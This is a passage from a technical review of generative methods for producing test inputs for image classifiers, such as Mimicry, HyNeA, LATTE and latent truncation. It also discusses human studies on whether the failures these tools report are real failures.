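That generator is a StyleGAN, a GAN that first converts the random latent vector into an intermediate vector $w$, with a separate part for each layer of the network that generates the image. In the version that Mimicry mostly uses, the first three layers mainly affect shape and perspective, the next four affect texture and finer structure, and the rest affect colour. Replacing only the parts of a blue car's $w$ for the last layers with those of a white truck should therefore give something like a white car. A plain VAE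 has a single latent vector, and changing one coordinate may alter several of these features at once.

Mimicry works as follows for a tester who wants to examine the digit 5:

1. The program asks the StyleGAN for a 5 and runs the classifier on the picture. If the classifier returns another digit, the program draws a new picture.
2. It finds the class with the second-highest score, say 6, and makes that the target.
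3. It generates a 6 and takes its intermediate vector, $w_g$, along with the vector of the 5, $w_0$.
4. It blends the two vectors layer by layer. For layer $l$, the new vector is $w'_l = \kappa_l w_{0,l} + (1-\kappa_l)w_{g,l}$, where $\kappa_l$ is the share taken from the 5.
5. It generates a picture from the blend, runs the classifier, and uses a genetic algorithm to improve the shares $\kappa_l$.

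For two classes, the main objective is to minimise

$$\frac{|\hat y_5-\hat y_6|}{\hat y_5+\hat y_6},$$

where $\hat y_5$ and $\hat y_6$ are the classifier's scores. The numbers below are invented, but they show how a search might go.

| Picture | Share of the 5 in shape layers | Share in other layers | Score for 5 | Score for 6 | Objective | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
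| Blend A | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Blend B | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Blend C | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In blend A, the lower curve of the 5 has closed into a loop, and the classifier returns 6. Blend B opens the loop slightly, and the classifier returns 5 again. Blend C is almost exactly on the boundary. The last column gives the straight-line distance between the classifier's scores and a perfect tie, in which the two classes score 0.5 each and the rest score zero. Weissl and colleagues use this distance to evaluate the result.

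If the target stays fixed, a picture can get a perfect score of zero even when the classifier clearly assigns it to a third class. This would happen with scores of 0.10 for 5, 0.10 for 6 and 0.80 for 3. Mimicry lets the target change during the search, which prevents this problem as long as the program looks up the strongest rival for each new picture.

A second objective rewards blends whose shares differ from those already tried, so it encourages variety in the pictures only indirectly. On greyscale digits, for example, two blends that differ only in the colour layers could look much the same.

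Automatic targeting also limits what Mimicry can find. It targets the second most probable class, which is the one the network already tends to confuse with the seed, but another confusion may be more harmful. A tester worried about a particular mistake would do better to set the target by hand. The first step also discards images that the classifier gets wrong from the start. Many of these may be poorly generated, but some could be confident errors that boundary searches miss, so it would be worth having people look at them.

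### How well Mimicry reaches the boundary

Weissl and colleagues compared Mimicry with SINVAD on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and the first ten classes of ImageNet. They also ran DeepJanus, which edits digits as curves, on the first three datasets. Each tool produced ten pictures per class and could run the classifier up to 15,000 times per picture.

Mimicry's pictures were closer to the boundary on every dataset, although the difference from SINVAD on MNIST was small enough to be due to chance. According to the abstract of the published version, they were up to 25 times closer. The table also gives the escape ratio, the share of final pictures for which the seed's class is no longer among the classifier's top two. For example, a search that starts from a 5 and ends between 3 and 8 has escaped, and its final picture is not useful for examining the boundary of 5.

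| Dataset | Escape ratio, Mimicry | Escape ratio, SINVAD | Seconds per 15,000 predictions, Mimicry | Seconds, SINVAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 0.01 | 79 | 3.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0 | 0.05 | 77 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 0.23 | 78 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.30 | 81 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.07 | 0.59 | 413 | 7.8 |

Mimicry clearly has better control on the harder datasets. Part of the gap reflects different goals, since an untargeted SINVAD search only has to change the predicted class and has no objective that keeps the original class in second place. SINVAD also stopped early on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because it shrinks its mutations when it makes no progress and eventually ends the search. On these two datasets it used the fewest predictions possible, although both tools had the same budget.

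For the same number of predictions, Mimicry took about 24 times as long as SINVAD on MNIST and 53 times as long on ImageNet. On MNIST, both tools get close to the boundary and rarely escape, so the faster SINVAD may be the more sensible choice for a tester who only needs pictures near the boundary.

### What people saw in the pictures

Weissl and colleagues then showed online assessors ten pictures per tool and dataset. About 20 assessors gave usable answers for each dataset. They selected every class they recognised, or none. The first column of the table shows label preservation and the third shows validity.

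| Mimicry's pictures | Saw the original class | Saw the target class | Saw any class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.460 | 0.422 | 0.965 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.944 |
| SVHN | 0.240 | 0.325 | 0.865 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.470 | 0.089 | 0.803 |
| ImageNet | 0.188 | 0.064 | 0.711 |

Mimicry's validity was higher than SINVAD's on all five datasets, but the ImageNet figures, 0.711 and 0.707, are too close to separate the two with ten pictures each. A picture can also count as valid when it no longer shows its intended subject. On ImageNet, at least 46% of the answers named a class other than the two whose boundary Mimicry was exploring. The ten classes include three kinds of shark and two kinds of ray, so some of these answers may come from confusing similar fish. The study doesn't report ratings of real photographs, which would have shown how many.

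*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) studies one possible remedy, truncating the latent vectors so that the search stays nearer to typical pictures.

### Whether an ambiguous picture can be a failure

Weissl and colleagues state that a model may classify a boundary input correctly or incorrectly. In the example, the model classifies blend C as 5 and would classify a slightly different blend as 6. If people can't decide between 5 and 6 either, neither answer is a failure. On MNIST, fewer than half of the assessors' answers included the original digit, so a tester who relied on the seed's label could report many failures that most people would not consider failures.

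The ratings are more useful for locating the true boundary. The classifier's scores are nearly tied on every one of these pictures. On MNIST, people's ratings were almost tied too, at 0.460 against 0.422, which suggests that the classifier switches from one digit to the other roughly where people do. On CIFAR-10, people saw the original class five times as often as the target, so the classifier seems to switch away from the original class too early. Ten pictures are only weak evidence, but this fits the classifier's lower accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is 81% compared with over 90% on MNIST.

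DeepJanus shows how the choice of measure can mislead. Its MNIST pictures were further from the boundary than Mimicry's, so it did worse on the main measure. But assessors saw the original digit in 69% of cases and the target in only 9%. If the classifier returns the wrong digit for a picture in which assessors recognised the original, that is much stronger evidence against it than any result on a perfectly balanced blend. A tester who wants failures should prefer pictures that are easy for people and hard for the classifier, and boundary distance measures only how hard they are for the classifier.

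For ambiguous pictures, failure could instead be defined as a confident answer. If people split evenly between 5 and 6, for example, a good classifier should give both digits similar scores. Testing for confident answers is reasonable, but Mimicry is badly suited to it because it searches for pictures on which the scores are already balanced. Also, if a deployed system passes every picture with a top score below 0.9 to a person, nearly all of Mimicry's pictures would go to that person and cause no harm.

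### HyNeA

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, which targets failures more directly by searching for an image that stays close to the original but that the system gets wrong.

The design builds on ControlNet, a method for steering a diffusion model without retraining it. ControlNet leaves the original layers unchanged and adds a trainable copy of some of them, whose output adjusts the output of the originals:

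$$\text{new output} = \text{original layer} + \gamma \times \text{added layer}.$$

The strength $\gamma$ starts at zero, so the added layers have no effect at first. Developers normally train these layers on thousands of pictures paired with instructions, such as a street scene and a map of where the cars should be, but a tester has no such pairs for failures that nobody has found yet.

HyNeA therefore trains the added layers separately for each test. It generates a picture from random noise, such as a goldfish, checks that the classifier recognises it, and picks a target class. It then repeatedly adjusts the added layers to reduce

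$$\mathcal L = \lVert A-B\rVert_F - \log \hat y_t,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the original and current pictures and $\hat y_t$ is the score for the target class. The first term is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel differences. The second is 3.0 when the target's score is 0.05, 0.69 when it is 0.50 and 0.01 when it is 0.99. Unlike Mimicry's objective, this loss keeps falling after the scores are tied, so it pushes the picture across the boundary. The program stops once the system returns a wrong answer.

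HyNeA calculates how to adjust the layers by tracing each weight's effect through the whole diffusion process and the classifier. It therefore needs access to the classifier's internals, whereas SINVAD and Mimicry need only the classifier's output. Weissl and colleagues call the method "dataset-free", meaning that it needs no collection of example failures, but the diffusion model still needs a dataset for training.

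They tested HyNeA on three ImageNet classifiers, a network that recognises 40 facial attributes, and YOLOv8, which detects objects in road scenes. They compared it with GIFTbench, the noise-based search from Maryam and colleagues' benchmark, and with a version of Mimicry that used HyNeA's loss in place of its own objectives.

On ImageNet, HyNeA changed the classifier's output in every test, always to the intended class. Mimicry changed the output in 82% to 95% of tests. HyNeA needed about 25 predictions per test, against roughly 2,500 for Mimicry, but each HyNeA step is slow. On one classifier, HyNeA took 94 seconds on average and Mimicry took 109. On faces, HyNeA took 221 seconds and Mimicry took 52.

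The study also reports an escape ratio of up to 0.52 for Mimicry on ImageNet. The earlier paper reported 0.07, but the two numbers aren't comparable because the objective and the formula both changed. The new formula counts a test as escaped when the final predicted class wasn't among the seed's top two classes, while the old one was based on whether the seed's class was still among the final top two.

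The human ratings matter more for the question of failures. Twenty assessors judged pictures from ImageNet classes:

| Tool | Still saw the original class | Realism, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 0.787 | 0.750 |
| Mimicry with HyNeA's loss | 0.287 | 0.388 |
| GIFTbench | 0.463 | 0.438 |

HyNeA's large advantage over Mimicry probably comes from the diffusion model and the way HyNeA steers it, since both methods used the same loss. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how well Mimicry's original search for balanced scores works. The GIFTbench figures are based on only four pictures, and agreement between assessors was modest.

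HyNeA changed the system's answer every time, but only 78.7% of the human judgements confirmed the original label, so not every changed answer was an error. There were no human ratings for faces or road scenes. This is a serious gap, because HyNeA can change the answer by changing what the image shows. If it removes a smile and the network stops answering "smiling", or paints out a car and YOLOv8 stops detecting it, neither system has made a mistake. The term for pixel differences discourages such edits but doesn't prevent them, and someone would have to look at the images to tell how often they happened.

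## Controlling how far tests stray from typical inputs

Most generators have a setting that controls how far their pictures can move from ordinary ones. In HyNeA it is the learning rate, which sets how strongly the program adjusts its added layers at each step. Weissl and colleagues tried nine ranges of learning rates on ImageNet. At the lowest rates, generating a single test could take 20 minutes. Higher rates cut this to under about 200 seconds, but people rated the pictures as less realistic. HyNeA normally keeps adjusting a picture until the classifier's answer changes, so lower rates slow the search without reducing the number of failures it finds. The step size $\delta$ in the benchmark by Maryam and colleagues is a similar setting.

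Two studies from 2026 varied a setting of this kind and counted the failures. Merabishvili, Weissl and Stocco moved latent vectors towards the average, and Duan, Dwyer and Yang moved them towards other classes.

### Pulling latent vectors towards the average

StyleGAN, the generator in Mimicry, allows a correction called truncation:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w).$$

Here $w$ is the intermediate latent vector, $\bar w$ is the average of many such vectors, and $\psi$ is a number between 0 and 1. If one coordinate of $w$ is 3 and its average is 1, setting $\psi$ to 0.6 moves it to $1 + 0.6 \times 2 = 2.2$. Setting $\psi$ to 1 changes nothing, while setting it to 0 replaces every vector with the average. For a generator of faces, the average vector gives "a sort of an average face", according to *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). Truncation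 helps because unusual pictures are rare in the training data and generators tend to produce them badly.

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, measured how truncation affects precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall within the region covered by real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that fall within the region covered by generated ones. At $\psi = 0$, the strongest truncation, precision was high and recall was zero. As they relaxed the truncation, recall rose and precision fell. Heavily truncated faces looked good but had similar poses, colours and backgrounds. A less restricted setup produced more hats and sunglasses, but also some distorted faces. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) reports the same trade-off for generated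 bedrooms at $\psi = 0.5$.

Truncation is a problem for a tester who wants rare inputs, because it moves every unusual vector towards the average. This makes rare but valid images, such as a man in a strange hat, less likely along with invalid ones, such as a face with three eyes.

### Three ways to search with truncation

In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weissl and Stocco combined truncation with three searches, using Mimicry's generators for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

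Style mixing with binary search replaces Mimicry's genetic algorithm. Suppose the seed is a 4. The program generates it without truncation, notes which other class the classifier scores highest, say 9, and regenerates the 4 at the chosen $\psi$. It then blends the truncated vectors of the 4 and a 9 in selected layers, with $\lambda$ as the share of the 9. If the classifier returns 9 at $\lambda = 0.5$, the program tries 0.25. If the classifier returns 4 there, the program tries 0.375. Ten steps locate a switch between 4 and 9 to within about a thousandth of the range of $\lambda$. The program keeps the result only if it closely resembles the truncated 4 on two measures of image similarity. If the classifier's answer changes more than once as $\lambda$ increases, the search may miss the switch nearest the seed.

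First-flip search lowers $\psi$ in steps from 1.0 and stops at the first picture that the classifier no longer puts in the original class, so it needs no rival class. But the picture may really have changed class. In *Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs*, Dobler, Hübscher and colleagues (2022) generated flower paintings with a StyleGAN and pulled the vectors towards the average over all paintings, which made the flowers gradually disappear. The flowers stayed when they used a separate average for flower paintings. Merabishvili and colleagues do not say which kind of average they used.

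Adaptive truncation chooses $\psi$ separately for each seed. Ordinarily, the program discards a seed if the classifier gets it wrong or is not confident enough. The adaptive version instead lowers $\psi$ in steps, to a minimum of 0.5, until the classifier labels the seed correctly with enough confidence, and then starts style mixing from there. A seed accepted at 0.85 keeps more of its unusual features than it would at a fixed 0.6. Seeds accepted only after $\psi$ is lowered also tend to lie near the decision boundary, so a small further change often changes the classifier's prediction.

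### What the assessors confirmed

For each setting, Merabishvili and colleagues collected 25 pictures on which the classifier's prediction had changed. Two assessors, who knew neither the setting nor the prediction, judged whether each picture was a valid example of its original class and settled disagreements by discussion. Every picture they confirmed had kept its label and was therefore a real failure, so these results are stronger evidence than a count of changed predictions.

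The table gives the number of confirmed pictures out of 25, the number of seeds tried, and the diversity of the confirmed pictures. Diversity is the average difference between pairs of these pictures, as measured by a neural network.

| Setting | MNIST confirmed (seeds) | Diversity | Fashion-MNIST confirmed (seeds) | Diversity | CIFAR-10 confirmed (seeds) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
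| $\psi = 1.0$ | 11 (504) | 0.194 | 23 (431) | 0.240 | 13 (275) | 0.424 |
| $\psi = 0.9$ | 12 (518) | 0.224 | 24 (502) | 0.236 | 13 (249) | 0.404 |
| $\psi = 0.8$ | 16 (461) | 0.215 | 25 (718) | 0.173 | 16 (252) | 0.400 |
| $\psi = 0.7$ | 14 (549) | 0.190 | 25 (706) | 0.203 | 15 (249) | 0.406 |
| $\psi = 0.6$ | 20 (455) | 0.152 | 24 (392) | 0.166 | 17 (158) | 0.383 |
| $\psi = 0.5$ | 17 (448) | 0.143 | 25 (526) | 0.170 | 16 (118) | 0.338 |
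| Adaptive | 15 (161) | 0.252 | 22 (169) | 0.214 | 13 (255) | 0.421 |
| First-flip | 19 (499) | 0.156 | 25 (93) | 0.227 | 16 (266) | 0.386 |

On MNIST, lowering $\psi$ from 1.0 to 0.6 raised the number of confirmed failures from 11 to 20 and reduced diversity by about a fifth. Lowering it further to 0.5 reduced diversity slightly more and confirmed no more failures. On Fashion-MNIST, the assessors already accepted 23 of the 25 pictures without truncation, so there was little to gain, and diversity at 0.6 was almost a third lower. The trade-off was best on CIFAR-10, where lowering $\psi$ to 0.6 cut the number of seeds the search needed from 275 to 158, raised the number of pictures the assessors confirmed from 13 to 17, and reduced diversity by only a tenth.

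With 25 pictures per setting, most of these differences are uncertain. On MNIST, the confirmed share has a standard error of 8 to 10 percentage points. The rise from 11 to 20 on MNIST is probably real, although 0.6 was the best of several settings. The rise from 13 to 17 on CIFAR-10 could easily be chance, as could the difference between 0.6 and 0.5 on any of the datasets.

Merabishvili and colleagues also report a "fault rate", which they define as the share of validated pictures that the classifier gets wrong. By that definition every rate should be 100%, because the assessors saw only pictures on which the classifier's answer had changed. The published figures are instead the number of confirmed pictures divided by the number of seeds tried. For MNIST without truncation, that is 11 out of 504, or 2.18%. This rate measures how productive the search is, not how often the classifier fails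 on valid inputs. The seed counts also seem inconsistent, since the text mentions 20 seeds per class for MNIST, or 200 in all, while the table lists more than 440 for every fixed setting.

If the counts in the table are right, adaptive truncation needed about 11 seeds per confirmed failure on MNIST, compared with 23 at a fixed 0.6, and its pictures were the most varied of all. Twelve of its 15 confirmed failures came from rescued seeds. People judge only the 25 finished pictures, not the seeds, and they confirmed 15 of the adaptive pictures and 20 of those at 0.6. The adaptive method therefore saves computation but takes slightly more human effort per failure, although Merabishvili and colleagues say that it minimises human effort. On CIFAR-10 it hardly differed from using no truncation.

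They also call first-flip the most efficient search for finding faults. This is true on Fashion-MNIST, where 93 seeds gave 25 confirmed failures, but not on MNIST or CIFAR-10. For each confirmed failure, first-flip needed more than twice as many seeds as adaptive truncation on MNIST, and more than twice as many as style mixing at 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

### LATTE

Duan, Dwyer and Yang describe their tool, LATTE, in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*. Its generator is a VQ-VAE, a VAE whose decoder accepts only vectors from a fixed, learned list called a codebook. To test a picture of an 8, LATTE works as follows:

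1. It encodes the 8 and an "anchor", a picture from another class, such as a 9.
2. It divides the line between the two latent codes into ten equal segments and moves the code of the 8 along $E$ of them, so that $z_{\text{new}} = z_{\text{seed}} + \frac{E}{10}(z_{\text{anchor}} - z_{\text{seed}})$. The default is $E = 3$.
3. It replaces each vector in the new code with the nearest one in the codebook.
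4. It decodes the result and runs the classifier on it.

Suppose one number in the code is 2 for the seed and 6 for the anchor, and the codebook contains 2, 3 and 4. With $E = 3$, the number becomes 3.2, which snaps to 3. With $E = 1$, it becomes 2.4 and snaps back to 2, so that part of the code is unchanged. Snapping ensures that the decoder receives only vectors it was trained on, though an unfamiliar combination of these vectors can still produce an odd picture.

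LATTE makes one image from each pair of seed and anchor by moving towards another class, on the assumption that the decision boundary lies in that direction. It does this without querying the classifier, so unlike SINVAD and Mimicry, it doesn't search for the boundary.

Duan and colleagues compared the three tools on 100 seed pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly. They counted a failure whenever the classifier's label changed. They also measured "semantic drift", the distance between the seed and the new picture in the feature space of DINOv2, a large vision network. This distance is zero if the network's feature vectors for the two pictures differ at most in scale.

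| Dataset and classifier | Failures: SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE | Drift: SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 298 | 2,314 | 2,875 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 612 | 4,062 | 4,802 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

LATTE found the most failures with the least drift, and it was also the fastest. On MNIST, LATTE took about 9 seconds for 10,000 tests, compared with 11 to 12 for SINVAD and nearly 40 for Mimicry. It also produced the greatest variety of changed answers per seed, but this is partly because it draws its anchors evenly from all the other classes.

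Duan and colleagues give the number of tests both as 10,000 per seed and as 10,000 in total, so LeNet-5 failed either 0.3% or 29% of LATTE's tests. The figure is probably the total, because LATTE found a similar number of failures in a separate experiment with 10,000 tests in all. Each seed would then have had only 100 tests. That suits a tool that makes each picture in one step, but it is very little for Mimicry, whose developers allowed 15,000 predictions for a single picture.

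In the separate experiment, a failure meant that two networks disagreed, as in CIT4DNN. Each tool generated 10,000 pictures per dataset.

| Dataset | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 264 | 718 | 2,756 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 |
| SVHN | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 |

LATTE also covered more pairs of conflicting answers, even when Duan and colleagues compared equal numbers of failures from each tool. However, as with CIT4DNN, the networks disagreed more often than they could on real pictures. Given their error rates on MNIST, they can disagree on at most 2.3% of real pictures, but they disagreed on 27.6% of LATTE's. LATTE's pictures must therefore be much harder than real ones, or much less clear.

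Because each tool used its own generator, Duan and colleagues describe the results as comparisons of complete pipelines. In their tests, images from a VQ-VAE resembled the training data more closely than images from a plain VAE, so some of LATTE's lead over SINVAD may come from the generator.

### What a changed prediction establishes

Every seed in the single-network experiment was correctly classified, so a changed prediction is an error only if the new image still shows the seed's class. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that a change is not a definitive error and treat it as a sign that the network is too sensitive, but whether the network is too sensitive depends on what changed in the image.

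*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) makes this distinction explicit. Its tool, Detect, changes one feature of a generated image at a time and uses a vision-language model to assess whether that feature is relevant to the task. If a network is trained to detect glasses, its output should change when the glasses disappear, but not when the eyebrows do. LATTE deliberately moves inputs towards another class, so it is likely to alter the features that should affect the output.

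Low drift doesn't guarantee that an image keeps its label. Closing the top of a 4 with one short stroke can turn it into a 9, while thickening every line changes far more of the image but leaves it a 4. Nobody checked the labels of LATTE's images. There is also no count of how many of the tested model's answers changed when the VQ-VAE only encoded and decoded the seeds, so the reconstruction may have caused some of the changes.

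LATTE's count measures how often a network changes its answer within the first 30% of the way to another class. Since LATTE generates its images without using the network, a tester could compare two networks on the same images. To learn which network changes its answer too early, the tester would still need people to judge where the class changes.

### Whether realism has to cost failures

When Duan and colleagues raised $E$ from 1 to 5, the number of changed answers grew, but it began to level off at 3 or 4. Drift kept rising, and on MNIST it went from 0.11 at $E = 3$ to about 0.29 at $E = 5$. They chose 3 as the best compromise. (For LeNet-5 at that setting, the text reports over 4,300 failures and the table 2,875, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.)

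Choosing $E$ means trading closeness to the seed against the number of changed answers, and a changed answer is a real failure only if people still see the original class in the picture. Suppose that 3,000 answers change at $E = 3$ and people still see the original class in 60% of those pictures, while 4,000 change at $E = 5$ and people still see it in 30%. The more cautious setting then gives 1,800 real failures and the bolder one 1,200. These percentages are invented because nobody has measured the real ones, and different percentages could reverse the result.

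The truncation study includes human judgements, which LATTE lacks. On MNIST, more realistic images came with more confirmed failures, which makes sense because unreadable digits don't count as failures. HyNeA's results on ImageNet suggest that a better generator can improve both realism and the number of confirmed failures.

Truncation reduces variety. A tester who sets $\psi$ to 0.6 may get more usable failures from each hour of human checking, but they will come from a narrower range of inputs, and a fault that appears only on unusual inputs can go unnoticed. Adaptive truncation seems a sensible compromise on MNIST, where it kept the variety, but the CIFAR-10 results give no reason to expect the same gain elsewhere. Testers probably have to find the best setting for each dataset by having people judge a small batch of pictures at several values before generating the rest.

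## Whether people agree that the generated failures are failures

In two studies, people judged whether the pictures that testing tools reported as failures really were failures. Riccio and Tonella compared five test generators, and Maryam and colleagues ran one search with three kinds of generative model. People confirmed far fewer failures than the tools reported. In the worst cases, they confirmed only about one in twenty.

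### Five generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella tested DeepXplore, DLFuzz, SINVAD, DeepJanus and Feature Perturbations, which alters the output of a GAN's first layers instead of its latent vector. Each tool made 100 misclassified pictures for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet, except that DeepJanus did not run on ImageNet. To save computation, they took all the seeds for each dataset from one class, the digit 5 for MNIST and SVHN, and pizza for ImageNet. All five tools counted any answer other than the seed's class as a failure.

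The assessors were paid crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For MNIST and SVHN, they could choose any of the ten digits or answer that the picture didn't show one. For ImageNet, they could choose pizza, the class the classifier had returned, another real-world object or no real-world object. Every survey included one picture with an obvious answer, and Riccio and Tonella used only the surveys in which the worker got it right.

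Riccio and Tonella had two people judge each picture and discarded it if the two disagreed about its validity. Validity is the share of the remaining pictures that people judged valid, and label preservation is the share of those valid pictures in which people still saw the seed's class. Under the tools' rule, the classifier had misclassified every picture, so a valid picture that kept its label is a confirmed failure. The table gives both percentages for the digits and the resulting number of confirmed failures.

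| Tool | MNIST valid | MNIST kept label | SVHN valid | SVHN kept label | Confirmed on SVHN, of 100 | Confirmed on ImageNet, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 41 | 17 |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 35 | 19 |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 6 | 5 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 28 | 20 |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | 4 | – |

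The most striking result is SINVAD's on SVHN. The assessors accepted 67 of its 100 pictures as valid, rejected 7 and disagreed about 26. SINVAD is a good generator by the usual standard of validity, but only about 6 of the 67 valid pictures still showed a 5. One of the others had become a 1. If the classifier also returned 1 for that picture, it was right, and the tool reported a correct answer as a failure.

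Riccio and Tonella don't say how often the classifier's answer matched the digit that people saw. The classifier may therefore have misread some of the other 61 pictures in a different way, such as by taking a 1 for a 7. But none of them shows it misreading a 5, which is the failure the tool reported.

DLFuzz did much better on MNIST, where people confirmed 98 of its 100 failures, because faint noise can hardly change a digit's shape. Oddly, half the valid pictures on SVHN apparently lost their label under the same kind of noise. The noise may accumulate, since the tools that edit pixels limit at most the size of each change, not the total. Or people may be unable to read these pictures reliably even without noise, since the house numbers in SVHN are only 32 pixels wide and sometimes include part of a neighbouring digit. Nobody rated the unaltered seeds, so the study's results can't separate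 the two explanations. Some of SINVAD's lost labels may also be misreadings, but the gap between 50% and 9% is much too large to be chance.

Feature Perturbations is a better comparison for SINVAD on ImageNet, because both tools used the same generator there, the large GAN BigGAN. People recognised a pizza in all 20 of Feature Perturbations' pictures. For SINVAD, they disagreed about 10 of the 20 and rejected 4 of the other 10. Riccio and Tonella think this is because Feature Perturbations, unlike SINVAD, keeps the generator's internal values within the range seen in training. That explanation fits the ImageNet result, but on MNIST the two tools preserved about the same share of labels, 54% and 58%. Staying within the training range seems to help keep a picture recognisable, but to help less in preserving a digit's label.

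Riccio and Tonella suggest combining the approaches by making new pictures with a generative model, checking that they are valid, and then using them as seeds for a tool that changes the pixels only slightly. The tester would get seeds that the original dataset lacks and labels that are less likely to change. People would still have to label the new seeds once.

### Automatic validators against people

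The same study ran two automatic validators on every picture, SelfOracle and the VAE-based validator from Dola and colleagues. Both measure how badly a VAE rebuilds a picture, but SelfOracle needs no second dataset to set its threshold. It fits a curve to the errors on the training data and sets the threshold at the value that only one training picture in 10,000 should exceed.

Both validators made large mistakes in both directions, rejecting images that people accepted and accepting images that people rejected. On SVHN, DeepJanus turns the photographed digits into black-and-white drawings, which look nothing like the training data. SelfOracle accepted one of the 100 drawings and the other validator accepted none, while people accepted 61% of those on which they agreed with one another. On ImageNet, both validators accepted all 20 of SINVAD's pictures, while people accepted 6 of the 10 on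 which they agreed. ImageNet is so varied that a VAE trained on it can reconstruct almost any texture, including a patchwork that shows no object.

Riccio and Tonella report that the validators matched human judgement 78% of the time and call this a good match. The figure looks less impressive beside a rule that simply accepts every picture:

| Dataset | Validator from Dola and colleagues | SelfOracle | Accept every picture |
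|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 67% | 83% | 96% |
| SVHN | 70% | 76% | 81% |
| ImageNet | 87% | 87% | 87% |

Neither validator beat that rule on any dataset. People called 19 of the MNIST pictures invalid, and both validators accepted all 19. One validator rejected 138 pictures and the other rejected 60, and people had accepted all of these. Dola and colleagues built their validator to recognise the training distribution, and a readable digit on a grey background is outside MNIST's. But a tester who uses it to choose which failures a person should check will discard valid ones.

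Even a perfect validator of this kind would have missed the main problem, which is that an image can turn into a different digit. A 5 that has become a clear 1 is a normal house number, well inside the training distribution, and both validators accepted every such image from SINVAD. A program has to compare the image with its seed to detect the change.

In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) present a validator that compares each altered picture with the original on 13 measures and learns from human labels how to combine them. A person labels the pictures for which the validator's confidence is too low. They tested it on altered CIFAR-10 pictures and on photographs of South Korean power equipment that a company had edited with a diffusion model to show Canadian weather. It averaged 97% accuracy, well above two single-measure validators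 given the same number of human labels.

Much of that performance comes from the human labels. The program needed people to label 49% of the CIFAR-10 pictures to reach 96% accuracy, and those labels are counted as correct. All the errors are therefore in the other 51%, where the program was wrong about 8% of the time. On the power equipment pictures, it needed labels for only 20% and was wrong on about 5% of the rest. This saves useful effort, but the tester needs an original picture to compare with and has to collect labels again for each new kind of picture.

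Validators can also be specialised. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) checks edited road scenes with a program that divides each picture into regions such as road and vehicles. The program wrongly accepted 3% of the edited pictures and wrongly discarded 18% of the valid ones. A tester may prefer that balance if generating pictures takes little compute, unless the discarded scenes are mostly unusual ones.

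### One search with three generative models

Riccio and Tonella's tools differ in both their search and their generator, so it is often unclear which of the two caused a bad result. Maryam and colleagues kept the search the same and changed the generator. Their search tries to minimise

$$\text{fitness}(x) = \sigma_{\text{expected}}(x) - \max_{i \neq \text{expected}} \sigma_i(x),$$

where $\sigma_i(x)$ is the classifier's score for class $i$. The search stops at the first picture with a negative fitness and reports it as a misclassification.

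The search starts with 25 variants of one seed. In each round it keeps the 10 best and makes 15 new ones by joining the front of one latent vector to the back of another and adding noise. It stops after at most 250 rounds. Maryam and colleagues tried two sizes of starting noise, one ten times the other, and gave each generator 100 seeds per task. The search skipped seeds that the classifier got wrong from the start. Pairs of assessors, 364 people in all, then judged the misclassified pictures in much the same way as before.

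The table shows the results with the larger steps. Each cell gives the number of misclassified pictures, how many of those were valid, and how many of the valid ones kept their label.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99, 73, 36 | 96, 67, 42 | 87, 35, 12 |
| SVHN | 66, 26, 8 | 83, 30, 15 | 95, 22, 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39, 12, 4 | 69, 22, 5 | 87, 54, 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14, 14, 9 | 85, 71, 23 | 87, 82, 46 |
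| ImageNet, pizza | 25, 20, 15 | 99, 86, 44 | 73, 73, 63 |

With the VAE on MNIST, the search succeeded on all 99 usable seeds. Both assessors accepted 73 of the resulting pictures as valid, and people confirmed 36 as failures because they still saw the original digit. With the diffusion model on SVHN, only 22 of the 95 reported failures were valid pictures, and people confirmed 4. With the same model on pizzas, all 73 pictures were valid, and people confirmed 63. Across the whole table, people confirmed 363 of 1,104 reported failures, or about a third.

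The validity figures in the two studies aren't directly comparable. Riccio and Tonella excluded pictures with split votes from the total, while Maryam and colleagues included them but counted as valid only the pictures that both assessors accepted. Part of the drop from 99 to 73 may therefore come from disagreement between assessors rather than from illegible digits.

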